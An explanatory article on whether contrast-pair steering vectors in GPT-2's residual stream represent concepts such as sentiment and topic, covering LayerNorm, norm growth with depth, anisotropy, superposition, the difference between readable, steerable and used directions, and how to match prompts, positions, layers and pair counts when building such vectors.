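# Whether contrast-pair directions in GPT-2's residual stream represent concepts such as sentiment and topic

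## GPT-2's residual stream and what it means for a direction to represent a concept

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. During each run, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. People who want different output usually change the prompt or retrain the weights, but they can also edit the activations while the model runs.

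One way to steer a language model's text with little compute starts with a contrast pair, two prompts meant to differ in one concept and match in everything else, such as "Love" and "Hate". Subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's gives a vector, and adding that vector during a later run often pushes the text toward the first prompt. Any vector added for this purpose is called a steering vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, changed the topic of GPT-2-XL's text this way, and Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in the much smaller GPT-2 small. It is less clear whether a vector that steers the text corresponds to something GPT-2 itself uses in its computation. The answer depends on where the activations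 are in the model and on what "represent" means.

### From tokens to next-token probabilities

GPT-2 is a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. Its tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, gives a vocabulary size of 50,257 and a limit of 1,024 tokens at once. For each token, the model looks up a vector in a learned table, the embedding matrix, and adds a second learned vector for the token's position. This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector kept at each token position. The vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 1,600 in GPT-2-XL.

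The stream then goes through a stack of blocks, 12 in GPT-2 small and 48 in GPT-2-XL. (When people speak of "layer 6" of GPT-2 they mean the sixth block.) A block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and then a feed-forward layer, which works on each position alone. Both follow the same rule, which *NormFormer* (2021) writes as

x ← x + Sublayer(LayerNorm(x)).

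Each sublayer computes an output from a rescaled copy of the stream and adds it back to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and all sublayer outputs so far. There are 24 of these outputs by the end of GPT-2 small and 96 by the end of GPT-2-XL. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself. The paper also points out that information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite. Activation addition adds a steering vector to the stream at a chosen layer and position, just as a layer adds its own output, so it needs no change to the weights.

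LayerNorm, the rescaling step, matters more for steering than its modest role suggests. For a vector x whose entries have mean μ and variance σ²,

LayerNorm(x) = g · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b,

where g and b are learned vectors that act entry by entry and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take x = (4, 0, 2, 2). The mean is 2 and the variance is 2, so before g and b the result is (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). Doubling x to (8, 0, 4, 4) gives exactly the same result. A sublayer therefore receives almost no information about the stream's overall length, and a steering vector has an effect only in proportion to the stream it joins: the same vector that swamps a short stream hardly turns a long one.

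After the last block, the model applies one more LayerNorm and multiplies by the unembedding matrix to produce one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The logit difference between two tokens is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for "great" is 2 higher than the logit for "terrible", "great" is about 7.4 times as probable. Experiments on sentiment often report the logit difference because it depends only on the two tokens being compared.

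Because the residual stream is a sum, a vector added at a middle layer can affect the logits in two ways. Later layers may respond to it. The vector also stays in the sum unchanged until the unembedding, where it can raise the logits of some tokens even if no later layer responds to it.

Radford and colleagues trained four sizes, with 12, 24, 36 and 48 blocks and widths of 768, 1,024, 1,280 and 1,600. They compared them by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each actual next token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. On WikiText-2, a benchmark of Wikipedia text, the smallest model scored 29.4 and the largest 18.3. (The smallest still goes by the label "117M" in places, although OpenAI's notes to its code, of which DagsHub keeps a copy, say that the paper's parameter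 counts were wrong.)

Researchers still study GPT-2, despite its limited abilities, because its weights are public, the small version runs on an ordinary computer, and many later models kept its basic structure of blocks that normalise, compute and add. They can also compare new results with earlier findings about it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-2 models up to GPT-2-XL to test whether LayerNorm can be removed after training, partly because LayerNorm makes this kind of analysis harder. Results in GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

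### Concepts as directions, and more of them than dimensions

If we ignore LayerNorm, we could rotate the residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get identical output. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the individual coordinates are not special. There is no reason to expect coordinate 300 of the 768 to mean anything, so a search for a concept in the stream has to consider directions in general. A direction here is a vector of length one, because only where it points matters. The dot product of an activation with a direction, called the projection, is a single number that measures how far the activation points that way.

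The idea that a concept might be a direction is older than transformers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that they could add and subtract the vectors that earlier neural networks assigned to words to get meaningful results. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen", as if one fixed step led from male to female. The pattern was less consistent than this example suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of such analogies but below 30% on a larger one.

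Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea its current form and popularised the name "linear representation hypothesis". If concepts 1, 2, 3 and so on are present with strengths a₁, a₂, a₃, and each has a direction d₁, d₂, d₃, then the activation is

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Only this last step is linear. The computation that determines how strongly sentiment is present in a text can be arbitrarily complex. Their main argument for expecting this format is that a neuron in the next layer can read a concept stored this way with a single dot product, whereas other formats would take several steps to decode. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, adds that LayerNorm may also favour this format, since its rescaling removes information stored in a vector's length but preserves information stored in its direction.

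The strong version of the hypothesis says that all concepts a network uses have linear directions. It has counterexamples, including one in GPT-2 small, where the days of the week lie on a circle. The weak version says that some concepts have linear directions. Lee and colleagues object that this is nearly impossible to refute, because any concept that fails the test can be excluded from the "some" afterwards. They want every claim to specify a model, a place in it, a concept and a body of text. For example, instead of "sentiment is linear", a paper could claim that sentiment is linear at layer 6 of GPT-2 small on film reviews, which an experiment could contradict.

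A space of 768 dimensions can contain at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, and English surely involves more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues propose that the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little, which they call superposition. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

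"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Each direction then has a cosine similarity of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If the features were weddings, cheerfulness, French, law and food, in that order around the pentagon, weddings would have a similarity of 0.31 with cheerfulness and food, and −0.81 with French and law.

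A text whose only concept is cheerfulness scores 0.31 on the weddings direction. A cheerful recipe, with cheerfulness and food both at strength 1, scores 0.62. The cheerfulness and food directions lie on either side of the weddings direction, so their components perpendicular to it cancel and their sum lies exactly along it. The recipe therefore has the same vector as a text mildly concerned with a wedding, and no measurement of that vector can distinguish the two. The overlap also affects steering, because a unit step toward weddings adds 0.31 to the scores for cheerfulness and food and subtracts 0.81 from the scores for French and law.

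Such confusion is tolerable only while few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) requires far fewer active features than dimensions, and far fewer dimensions than features. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so hundreds of dimensions have room for many more such directions than two do. The overlaps in GPT-2 can therefore be much smaller than 0.31, although there are many more of them.

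### Readable, steerable, used

The claim that a direction in GPT-2's residual stream represents sentiment can mean three things. The direction is readable if projecting activations onto it predicts the text's sentiment, steerable if adding it to the activations changes the output as intended, and used if the model's own computation relies on it.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, drew a related distinction between measuring a concept with a linear function and changing it by adding a vector. They proved that the two match if the ordinary dot product is replaced with another inner product, which they estimate from the model's vocabulary. They tested this on Llama-2, a later model from Meta. As Lee and colleagues point out, the proof covers only the vector that the unembedding multiplies. Most experiments, however,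 find that steering works best in the middle of the network. In GPT-2's middle layers, the claim that a direction measures a concept and the claim that adding it changes the concept therefore need separate evidence.

To test readability, a researcher projects the activations of fresh texts onto the direction and checks whether texts with the concept score higher than texts without it. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept outscores a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. A high AUROC can also come from a correlated cue. Park and colleagues warn that if most of the French text in a collection is about men, a probe for one of these concepts can pick up the other. If the AUROC drops to chance once the texts are balanced for such cues, that counts against the claim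 of readability.

A low score can also be misleading. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black against white pieces scored only 62–75%, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" scored 99%. The model did encode the information linearly, but in terms of a distinction that nobody had tried at first.

Steerability calls for an intervention. The output should shift toward the concept over many prompts, and by more than it does for a random vector of the same length; if the two do equally well, the claim fails. A second requirement is that unrelated predictions stay roughly where they were. Perplexity on ordinary text gives one check on such side effects. KL divergence gives another. With P(t) for the probability of token t before steering and Q(t) for its probability afterwards,

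KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t)),

summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when steering changes nothing, and moving an even choice between two tokens to 75–25 costs about 0.14 in natural logarithms.

A good probe cannot stand in for this test. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain that a steering vector is a displacement and a probe is a rule for computing a number, so the two behave differently when the coordinates change. Suppose we take the vector that the unembedding multiplies, stretch its first coordinate tenfold, and shrink the matching weights tenfold. The output stays the same, but a displacement of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), while a probe of (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1). Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine similarity falls from 1 to about 0.2. Earlier in the stream, LayerNorm prevents this particular change because stretching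 one coordinate alters the standard deviation it divides by. Even there, a probe only reads the activation, while a steering vector changes it.

The third claim, use, is the hardest to establish. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and stress that probing alone can never show use. They would accept adding a concept vector as one test of use, but that seems too generous, because a large added vector may put the stream in a state that no text would produce. Better evidence comes from directional patching, which replaces the component along the direction with its value on another input, and from directional ablation, which removes that component or fixes it at its average. If the model handles sentiment just as well after ablation, the direction was not needed at that layer, although the model could have relied on a second copy of the information elsewhere.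 *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) shows how much the results of such tests can differ. Erasing a linear subspace removed most of the information about grammatical number and about some sentiment concepts in restaurant reviews, but the paper claims precise control over the generated word only for "at least one concept".

A made-up residual stream of two numbers shows how a direction can be readable without being used. At the last layer, ignoring LayerNorm, the unembedding sets the logit of "great" to the second number and the logit of "terrible" to minus the second number. Positive reviews produce (3, 2) and negative ones (−3, −2). The first number separates the reviews perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but setting it to zero or adding ten to it leaves the logit difference for a positive review at 4. The same thing can easily happen in real networks. If layer 4 writes a sentiment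 signal and layer 6 is the last to read it, the signal is unused after that but still readable in the sum at layer 11, unless something has cancelled it.

For the same two reviews, subtracting the negative review's activation from the positive one's gives the steering vector (6, 4). Adding it to the negative review fully reverses the logit difference, from −4 to 4. The second component produces all of this change, and the vector's cosine similarity with the direction that the unembedding reads is only 0.55.

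## Measuring lengths and angles in GPT-2's residual stream before interpreting them

In GPT-2, a cosine similarity of 0.55 means little by itself, although in a toy stream of two numbers it would show that two vectors are partly aligned. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would almost never have a similarity that high, but it is slightly below average for the activations of two random words in the middle of GPT-2 small. Lengths also have to be judged against the stream at the same layer, because a vector that is long compared with the stream at one layer can be short compared with it at another.

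### The stream grows with depth

The length of a vector, or its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In GPT-2-XL, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer. This figure comes from dozens of prompts, most written by GPT-4 to resemble GPT-2's training text, and covers every token position except the first. The norms rise faster in the first few layers, then lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale from layer 5 to layer 41.

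Growth of 4.5% per layer multiplies the norm by 1.045ⁿ over n layers, which is about 1.85 from layer 6 to layer 20 and 8.3 over all 48 layers. A vector half as long as the stream at layer 6 is therefore 27% as long as the stream at layer 20. If we add it at layer 6 and no later layer responds to it, it is about 8% as long as the stream by the end. Most of an early steering vector's effect therefore probably comes from later layers responding to it.

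The residual stream grows faster per layer in GPT-2 small than in GPT-2-XL. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the stream's entries, which is proportional to the norm, rises from about 2 after the first block to nearly 16 after the last, or about 21% per layer on average. Moving a fixed vector by two or three layers in this model changes its size relative to the stream as much as moving it by a dozen layers in GPT-2-XL.

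The weights account for a good part of this growth. In GPT-2-XL, the matrices that produce the attention layers' outputs get larger with depth at about the same rate as the outputs themselves. Feed-forward layers given random inputs of a fixed size also return outputs that grow at this rate, at least in layers 30 to 43. (These outputs were much larger than the ones real text produces, so the mechanism is only partly clear.)

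Explanations of why training would produce such weights are more speculative. The favoured one is that LayerNorm makes old information hard to erase. To erase old information v from the stream, a layer has to add −v at the right length, but LayerNorm removes most of the information about that length from the layer's input. Writing each new piece of information 4.5% larger than the last doesn't depend on that length, and it makes the old information relatively smaller. One difficulty is that the stream shrinks in the later layers of some models from EleutherAI, a research group. Those models may be able to predict the LayerNorm scale well enough to cancel old information.

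A steering vector taken from the difference between two prompts' activations shrinks relative to the residual stream at later layers. Turner and colleagues measured the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" at each layer of GPT-2-XL and divided its norm by the norm of the stream it would be added to. This ratio, the relative norm, fell with depth. A coefficient of 5 therefore produces a larger change relative to the stream at layer 6 than at layer 20, so experiments at different layers are comparable only if they also report the relative norm.

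The same group tested whether the anger vector works only because it contains the embeddings of the two words. They added ten times the difference between those embeddings at layer 20, and the text became barely angrier, if at all. This is good evidence against that explanation, since the full vector contains the embedding difference at exactly this size. It does not show that the embedding direction is useless for steering, because early activations are much shorter than those at layer 20, and a longer vector in the same direction might have worked.

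### Unrelated activations already point the same way

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, sampled random words from different sentences and averaged the cosine similarities between their activations. The average would be 0 if activations pointed equally in all directions. In GPT-2 small it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and close to 1 at layer 12, an unevenness called anisotropy.

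Activations can have a high cosine similarity just because they share an offset. Suppose a positive review has the activation (10, 1) and a negative one has (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, even though they have opposite values in the only coordinate that differs. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. If each activation in GPT-2 were a shared offset plus a random part of constant length perpendicular to it, an average similarity of 0.6 would mean that the offset accounts for 60% of each activation's squared length.

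Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the average similarity of random words from each measured similarity. A word whose activations in different contexts have a similarity of 0.95 looks almost unaffected by context if random words average 0, but if they average 0.99, the word's activations are less similar to each other than those of random words. Centring is more direct: it subtracts the average activation from every vector before computing any cosines. Subtracting one prompt's activation from another's also removes any offset the two share.

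Centring does not remove every distortion. The cosine similarity of vectors u and v is a sum with one term for each coordinate,

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

so we can ask how much each coordinate contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. At layer 11 of GPT-2 small, three of the 768 coordinates supplied 81% of the average similarity. At layer 12, three supplied 97%, and one of them alone supplied 76%.

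A coordinate with a large constant value would raise every similarity equally without changing the ranking of pairs. To see whether the dominant coordinates also affected the ranking, Timkey and van Schijndel recomputed the similarities without the top three. The new similarities explained more than 99% of the variance in the originals in the embeddings, but only 35% at layer 11 and 23% at layer 12. A few coordinates therefore largely determine which tokens look similar in the last two layers.

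These coordinates affect GPT-2's predictions less than their size suggests. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero and measured the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions, and their values tracked token position and punctuation. However, the test zeroed each coordinate in the output of LayerNorm, after the coordinate had already contributed to the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by, so it did not measure any influence through that scale.

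Training can favour some coordinates, giving them large values, even though the architecture would let us rotate the whole stream without changing the output. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a 200-million-parameter model at Anthropic. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for draws from a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. The entries of a random direction behave like normal draws, so a stream without special coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3. The activations had a far higher kurtosis, and a random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3.

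They then trained models with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers that read it. These models performed as well as the original, but their streams had no extreme coordinates, which suggests that the coordinates are a side effect of training. The main suspected cause was Adam, the training algorithm, because it rescales the update to each weight separately. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, later trained a 12-million-parameter model with plain stochastic gradient descent, and the extreme coordinates did not appear. Neither experiment used GPT-2, though its dominant coordinates look like the same phenomenon.

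The remedy that Timkey and van Schijndel recommend is to standardise each coordinate:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ,

where mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i over many tokens. (LayerNorm instead uses the mean and standard deviation over the coordinates of a single activation.) Take two centred activations, (30, 1) and (30, −1), in a stream whose coordinates have standard deviations of 30 and 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.998. Standardising turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a similarity of 0. In GPT-2 and the other models tested, cosine similarities agreed better with human judgements of word similarity after this step, and the apparent loss of quality in late layers disappeared.

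Standardising complicates steering work because it rescales each coordinate. To convert back to the original residual stream, a researcher has to multiply each entry of a steering vector by sᵢ, the standard deviation of that coordinate, but divide each weight of a probe by it.

### How much similarity chance produces

Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine similarity of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. This is because we can rotate the space so that the first direction is (1, 0, 0, …), which makes the similarity equal to the first entry of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d entries add up to 1, and the entries all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d.

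The cosine similarity between random pairs of directions has a standard deviation of 0.036 in GPT-2 small and 0.025 in GPT-2-XL. About 95% of random pairs fall within ±0.07 in GPT-2 small and ±0.05 in GPT-2-XL. A similarity of 0.2 between two candidate sentiment directions in GPT-2 small is therefore more than five standard deviations from zero, even though the directions are 78 degrees apart.

The spread of cosine similarities between random directions is the right standard only for directions spread evenly over all the dimensions. If three equally variable coordinates carried all the variation, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity would be 1/√3, or 0.58, however wide the residual stream was. A better baseline for two sentiment directions is the similarity between directions built in the same way for unrelated concepts, such as sentiment and verb tense.

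### The first token is a special case

The measurements of norm growth leave out the first position because it behaves differently. In GPT-2-XL, the norm there rises sharply in the early layers, stays high and drops near the end. Baroni and colleagues found a similar jump in the 24-block GPT-2 Medium, where the first position's norm rises from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3, close to ten times the norm at other positions.

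The first position has no earlier positions to draw on, so a given first token has the same activations whatever text follows. Many attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) still give it much of their attention. Baroni and colleagues found that 55% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium gave the first token at least 30% of their attention.

A large norm at the first token can dominate an average over token positions. In a ten-token text with a norm of 3,600 at the first position and 400 at the others, the first token adds a vector of length 360 to the average. The other nine add vectors of length 40 each, so together they can match it only if they all point the same way. The problem also occurs in Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model from Alibaba. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that the standard deviation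 of the norm in that model was 7% of the mean across final prompt tokens and 479% across all prompt tokens.

GPT-2's activations at the first position are abnormal, but they cancel exactly in the subtraction if both prompts in a contrast pair begin with the same extra token. Turner and colleagues put GPT-2's end-of-text token in front of every prompt, so the steering vector is zero at that position. Without the extra token, "Love" and "Hate" would occupy the first position, and the steering vector there would be the difference between two abnormal activations.

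### What adding a vector does to length and angle

Let x be an activation of length r, s a unit direction and c the cosine similarity between them. Adding αs gives a vector y of length

‖y‖ = √(r² + 2αrc + α²),

and the cosine similarity between y and s becomes (rc + α) / ‖y‖. The coefficient therefore changes the length and the angle together, and how much it changes each depends on where x started. If x is perpendicular to s and has length 1, the results are as follows.

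| Length added | New length | Cosine similarity with s | Size of the original part after rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

The last column matters because LayerNorm rescales the stream before each sublayer, which shrinks the original activation's contribution without removing it. Increasing the length from 5 to 10 raises the similarity with s only from 0.98 to 0.995, but halves the original part. Beyond a certain strength, a larger coefficient mainly weakens the information from the prompt.

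The anger vector, an extreme case, worked at layer 20 with a coefficient of 10, which made it nearly ten times as long as the stream it was added to. Turner and colleagues infer as a rule of thumb that, after LayerNorm, around 90% of the stream comes from the vector. That would be right as a share of length if the vector and the stream pointed the same way, since 10/11 is 91%. If they were perpendicular, the vector would supply 100/101, or 99%, of the squared length. The 90% figure better describes how much strength the original stream loses, since LayerNorm shrinks it to a tenth of its usual size.

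GPT-2-XL still writes fluent sentences after such a change partly because the change is local. "Anger" and "Calm" are two tokens each, so in the prompt "I think you're" the vector is added only at "I" and "think". The activations at "you're" and at every generated token change only indirectly, through later attention layers that attend to those two positions. The figure of 90%, or 99%, applies only to "I" and "think".

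### Whether length matters once the angle is fixed

If LayerNorm discards the stream's length, perhaps steering should rotate activations without changing their length. Aparin and Gaintseva tested the assumptions behind this idea on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each concept, they first trained one probe on the raw activation, one on the activation rescaled to length one, and one on the length alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes for sentiment in short film-review excerpts reached 92.8%, 93.0% and 49.7% accuracy, respectively. Length alone never did better than 58% for any model or concept, so the readable information is in the angle, at least for sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness.

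They then steered with the angle and the length set separately:

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v),

where v is the unit vector along the part of x perpendicular to s. The number γ is the cosine similarity with s after steering, and β multiplies the original length. At γ = 0.3, perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 1.7 times its normal value whether they kept the length (β = 1) or raised it by 20% (β = 1.2). At γ = 0.7, perplexity was 152 times normal with the original length and 84 times normal with the longer one, while the effect on the target concept differed by less than two percentage points.

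They conclude that angle controls the concept and length controls stability. The effect of length has limited practical use, because a model is as broken in practice when its perplexity rises 84-fold as when it rises 152-fold. At the milder γ = 0.5, the longer activation lowered the perplexity ratio only from 8.0 to 6.2. In a separate comparison, restoring the original length after adding a vector in the ordinary way made little difference to either the concept or the perplexity.

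Their explanation for the effect at high strength is that a longer activation has more room for other information. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, since the next sublayer receives practically the same input for every value of β. However, β does change how much the later layers can turn the stream. They add outputs of the same size to a longer vector, so each output turns it less. A modest increase in length may help simply because it dampens the later layers' reaction to an unusual input.

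By these standards, the anger vector in GPT-2-XL should not work. If the activation is perpendicular to the added vector, reaching γ = 0.7 requires a vector about as long as the activation. The anger vector is ten times as long as the activation, which corresponds to γ = 0.995. The results probably differ because Aparin and Gaintseva changed the activation at every token position, including each new token, whereas the anger vector changed two positions near the start. The models also differ, so a safe angle for Llama does not directly indicate a safe coefficient for GPT-2.

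Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 also gives evidence about length. Baroni and colleagues divided every activation by a fixed average standard deviation instead of its own. They replaced one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model further after each replacement, because removing all of them at once broke it. The resulting version of GPT-2-XL had a perplexity of 11.0 on a filtered collection of text, compared with 10.7 for the original. On the unfiltered collection its average loss was extremely high, apparently because it was severely overconfident on a very small number of sequences.

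Baroni and colleagues show that a model like GPT-2 can work without LayerNorm after extra training, and they infer that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. But the original GPT-2 may still depend on LayerNorm in ways that the retrained one does not, because the extra training also changed the residual stream. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm after this training stayed between about 300 and 500 at all layers, partly because the training penalised differences in scale between positions.

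One such dependence involves confidence. A few neurons in GPT-2 Medium's last feed-forward layer write large vectors to the stream but shift all logits about equally. They mainly lengthen the stream, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and the logits move closer together. Fixing these neurons at their average value made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm, which was also more confident overall. GPT-2 therefore uses the length of the stream, even if that length doesn't represent sentiment or topic.

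The same mechanism can produce a side effect of steering. In the earlier example, "great" is 7.4 times as probable as "terrible", a logit difference of 2. Suppose we add a vector just before the final LayerNorm that is as long as the stream, perpendicular to it, and irrelevant to both words. The rescaling multiplies the logit difference by 0.71, to 1.41, so "great" is now only 4.1 times as probable. Without LayerNorm, the ratio would have stayed at 7.4. Someone looking only at the logits could mistake the drop for a shift toward negative sentiment.

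## Building a direction from contrasting prompts

Subtracting one prompt's activation from another's isolates a concept only if the prompts differ in nothing else. Suppose GPT-2's residual stream had just three coordinates, for sentiment, length and topic. A positive film review at (3, 1, 2) and a negative one at (−3, 1, 2) match in length and topic, so their difference is (6, 0, 0), which has only a sentiment component. A long positive film review at (3, 4, 2) and a short neutral remark at (0, 1, 0) differ by (3, 3, 2). The cosine similarity between this vector and the sentiment direction is 3/√22, or 0.64. Adding (3, 3, 2) to the residual stream would make text more positive, but also longer and more about films.

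The coordinates of GPT-2's actual residual stream have no such labels, so a researcher can't spot the problem by looking at the vector. The researcher has to prevent it by choosing the prompts carefully, then choosing the token position, the layer, the number of pairs and how to combine the pairs.

### Matching the prompts

The simplest steering vector comes from a single contrast pair:

v = h(p₊) − h(p₋),

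where h(p) is the activation for prompt p at the chosen layer and position. The formula assumes that the two prompts are alike in everything except the concept. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, name length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task as ways in which prompts often differ by accident. Single words such as "Love" and "Hate" avoid most of these differences but have associations of their own, so their difference may also contain romance, for example.

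A leading space can change how GPT-2 splits a word into tokens. The tokenizer usually attaches a space to the word that follows it, so " weddings" is one token, but "Weddings" without the space becomes "W", "edd" and "ings". Turner and colleagues therefore recommend starting prompts with a space. Their two-token prompts "Anger" and "Calm" have no leading space and start with the tokens "Ang" and "Cal". The activation at "Ang" cannot depend on later tokens, so it is the same whether the word is "Anger" or "Angela". At that position, the vector is the difference between the activations for two word fragments, and only the next position can reflect the whole words.

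Unequal lengths cause a similar problem. The single-pair method adds spaces to the end of the shorter prompt, then subtracts position by position. One pair that Turner and colleagues used was "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The activations at "I" cancel exactly, but the method then subtracts "do" from "talk", "not" from "about" and "talk" from "weddings". At the sixth position it subtracts "weddings" from a space. The pair did make GPT-2-XL write about weddings, but perhaps more because "weddings" was the fourth word of the first prompt than because of what the sentences mean. Putting the two spaces at the start of the shorter prompt would line up "talk about weddings constantly" in both prompts and leave mismatches only at the first three positions.

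Weddings have no natural opposite, so Turner and colleagues also built a wedding vector by subtracting the activations for a space from those for " weddings". They found that repeated spaces work best as the neutral second prompt and that the end-of-text token works notably poorly.

When they added "Love" minus a space, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with more abuse, but when they added "Love" minus "Hate", the continuation was affectionate. They conclude that subtracting an opposite helps to specify the direction, but the comparison is weak evidence. It rests on a few sampled sentences, and they added the first vector at layer 10, although they report that the love vector works best at layer 6. Subtracting the opposite may also help just by making the vector longer. In the three-coordinate example, subtracting a matched neutral text at (0, 1, 2) gives (3, 0, 0), which points the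 same way as (6, 0, 0) but is half as long, so the same coefficient adds half as much.

### Token position and layer

The single-pair method keeps a separate difference for every token position, so its steering vector is a short list of vectors. To get a single direction, we must choose one position or average over several. The activations for "The film was great" and "The film was awful" are identical until the last word, where the difference includes the identities of the two words. If both sentences continue with "Overall, I felt", we can record the activations at "felt" instead. That token is the same in both prompts, so any difference there must have come from the adjective through attention.

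*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition, which uses a different position. Each prompt is a question, such as whether the model consents to speaking in more slang, with two possible answers, (A) and (B). The model processes each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the target behaviour and once followed by the other letter. The method records the activation at the letter each time, averages the difference between the two activations over many questions and adds this average at every position after the user's prompt.

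The paired prompts differ only in the answer letter, but the letter is itself a confound. If "A" is the answer that shows the behaviour in a fraction p of the questions, the average includes 2p − 1 times the difference due to the letter alone. This term is zero when p is 0.5, but at 0.6 it is a fifth of the letter difference. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by letter, but could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the model, which is a reason not to build the vector from too early a layer.

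The best layer also seems to depend on the concept. In GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues found that the love vector works best at layer 6 and a more abstract vector for conspiracy theories works best at layer 23. Panickssery and colleagues tried adding their vectors at every layer of two chat versions of Llama 2. The effect was largest at and around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. They acknowledge that using the same coefficient at every layer could distort this comparison, because the magnitude of the residual stream grows with depth.

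They also compared layers on the same 50 questions per behaviour that they used for testing. Choosing the best of many layers this way tends to exaggerate the result, though probably not by much here, since neighbouring layers did about as well. Wang and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer and coefficient on a tenth of their test sentences and leaving those sentences out of the evaluation.

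A vector can be extracted from one layer and added at another. Vectors from layer 13 of Llama 2 also worked at other layers, and at some earlier ones they worked better than at layer 13. Their effect fell steeply around layer 17.

### How many pairs

With n₊ texts that have the concept and n₋ texts that lack it, the mean difference is

v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x₊) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x₋).

For matched pairs this equals the average of the single-pair differences. Its advantage is that accidental differences between individual prompts tend to cancel. Suppose the concept shifts the activation by a vector of length s, and each pair also has random differences with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The cosine similarity between the average over n pairs and the concept's true direction is then about

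s / √(s² + dσ²/n).

For s = 6, σ = 0.5 and the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, this value is 0.40 with one pair, 0.81 with ten pairs and 0.97 with a hundred.

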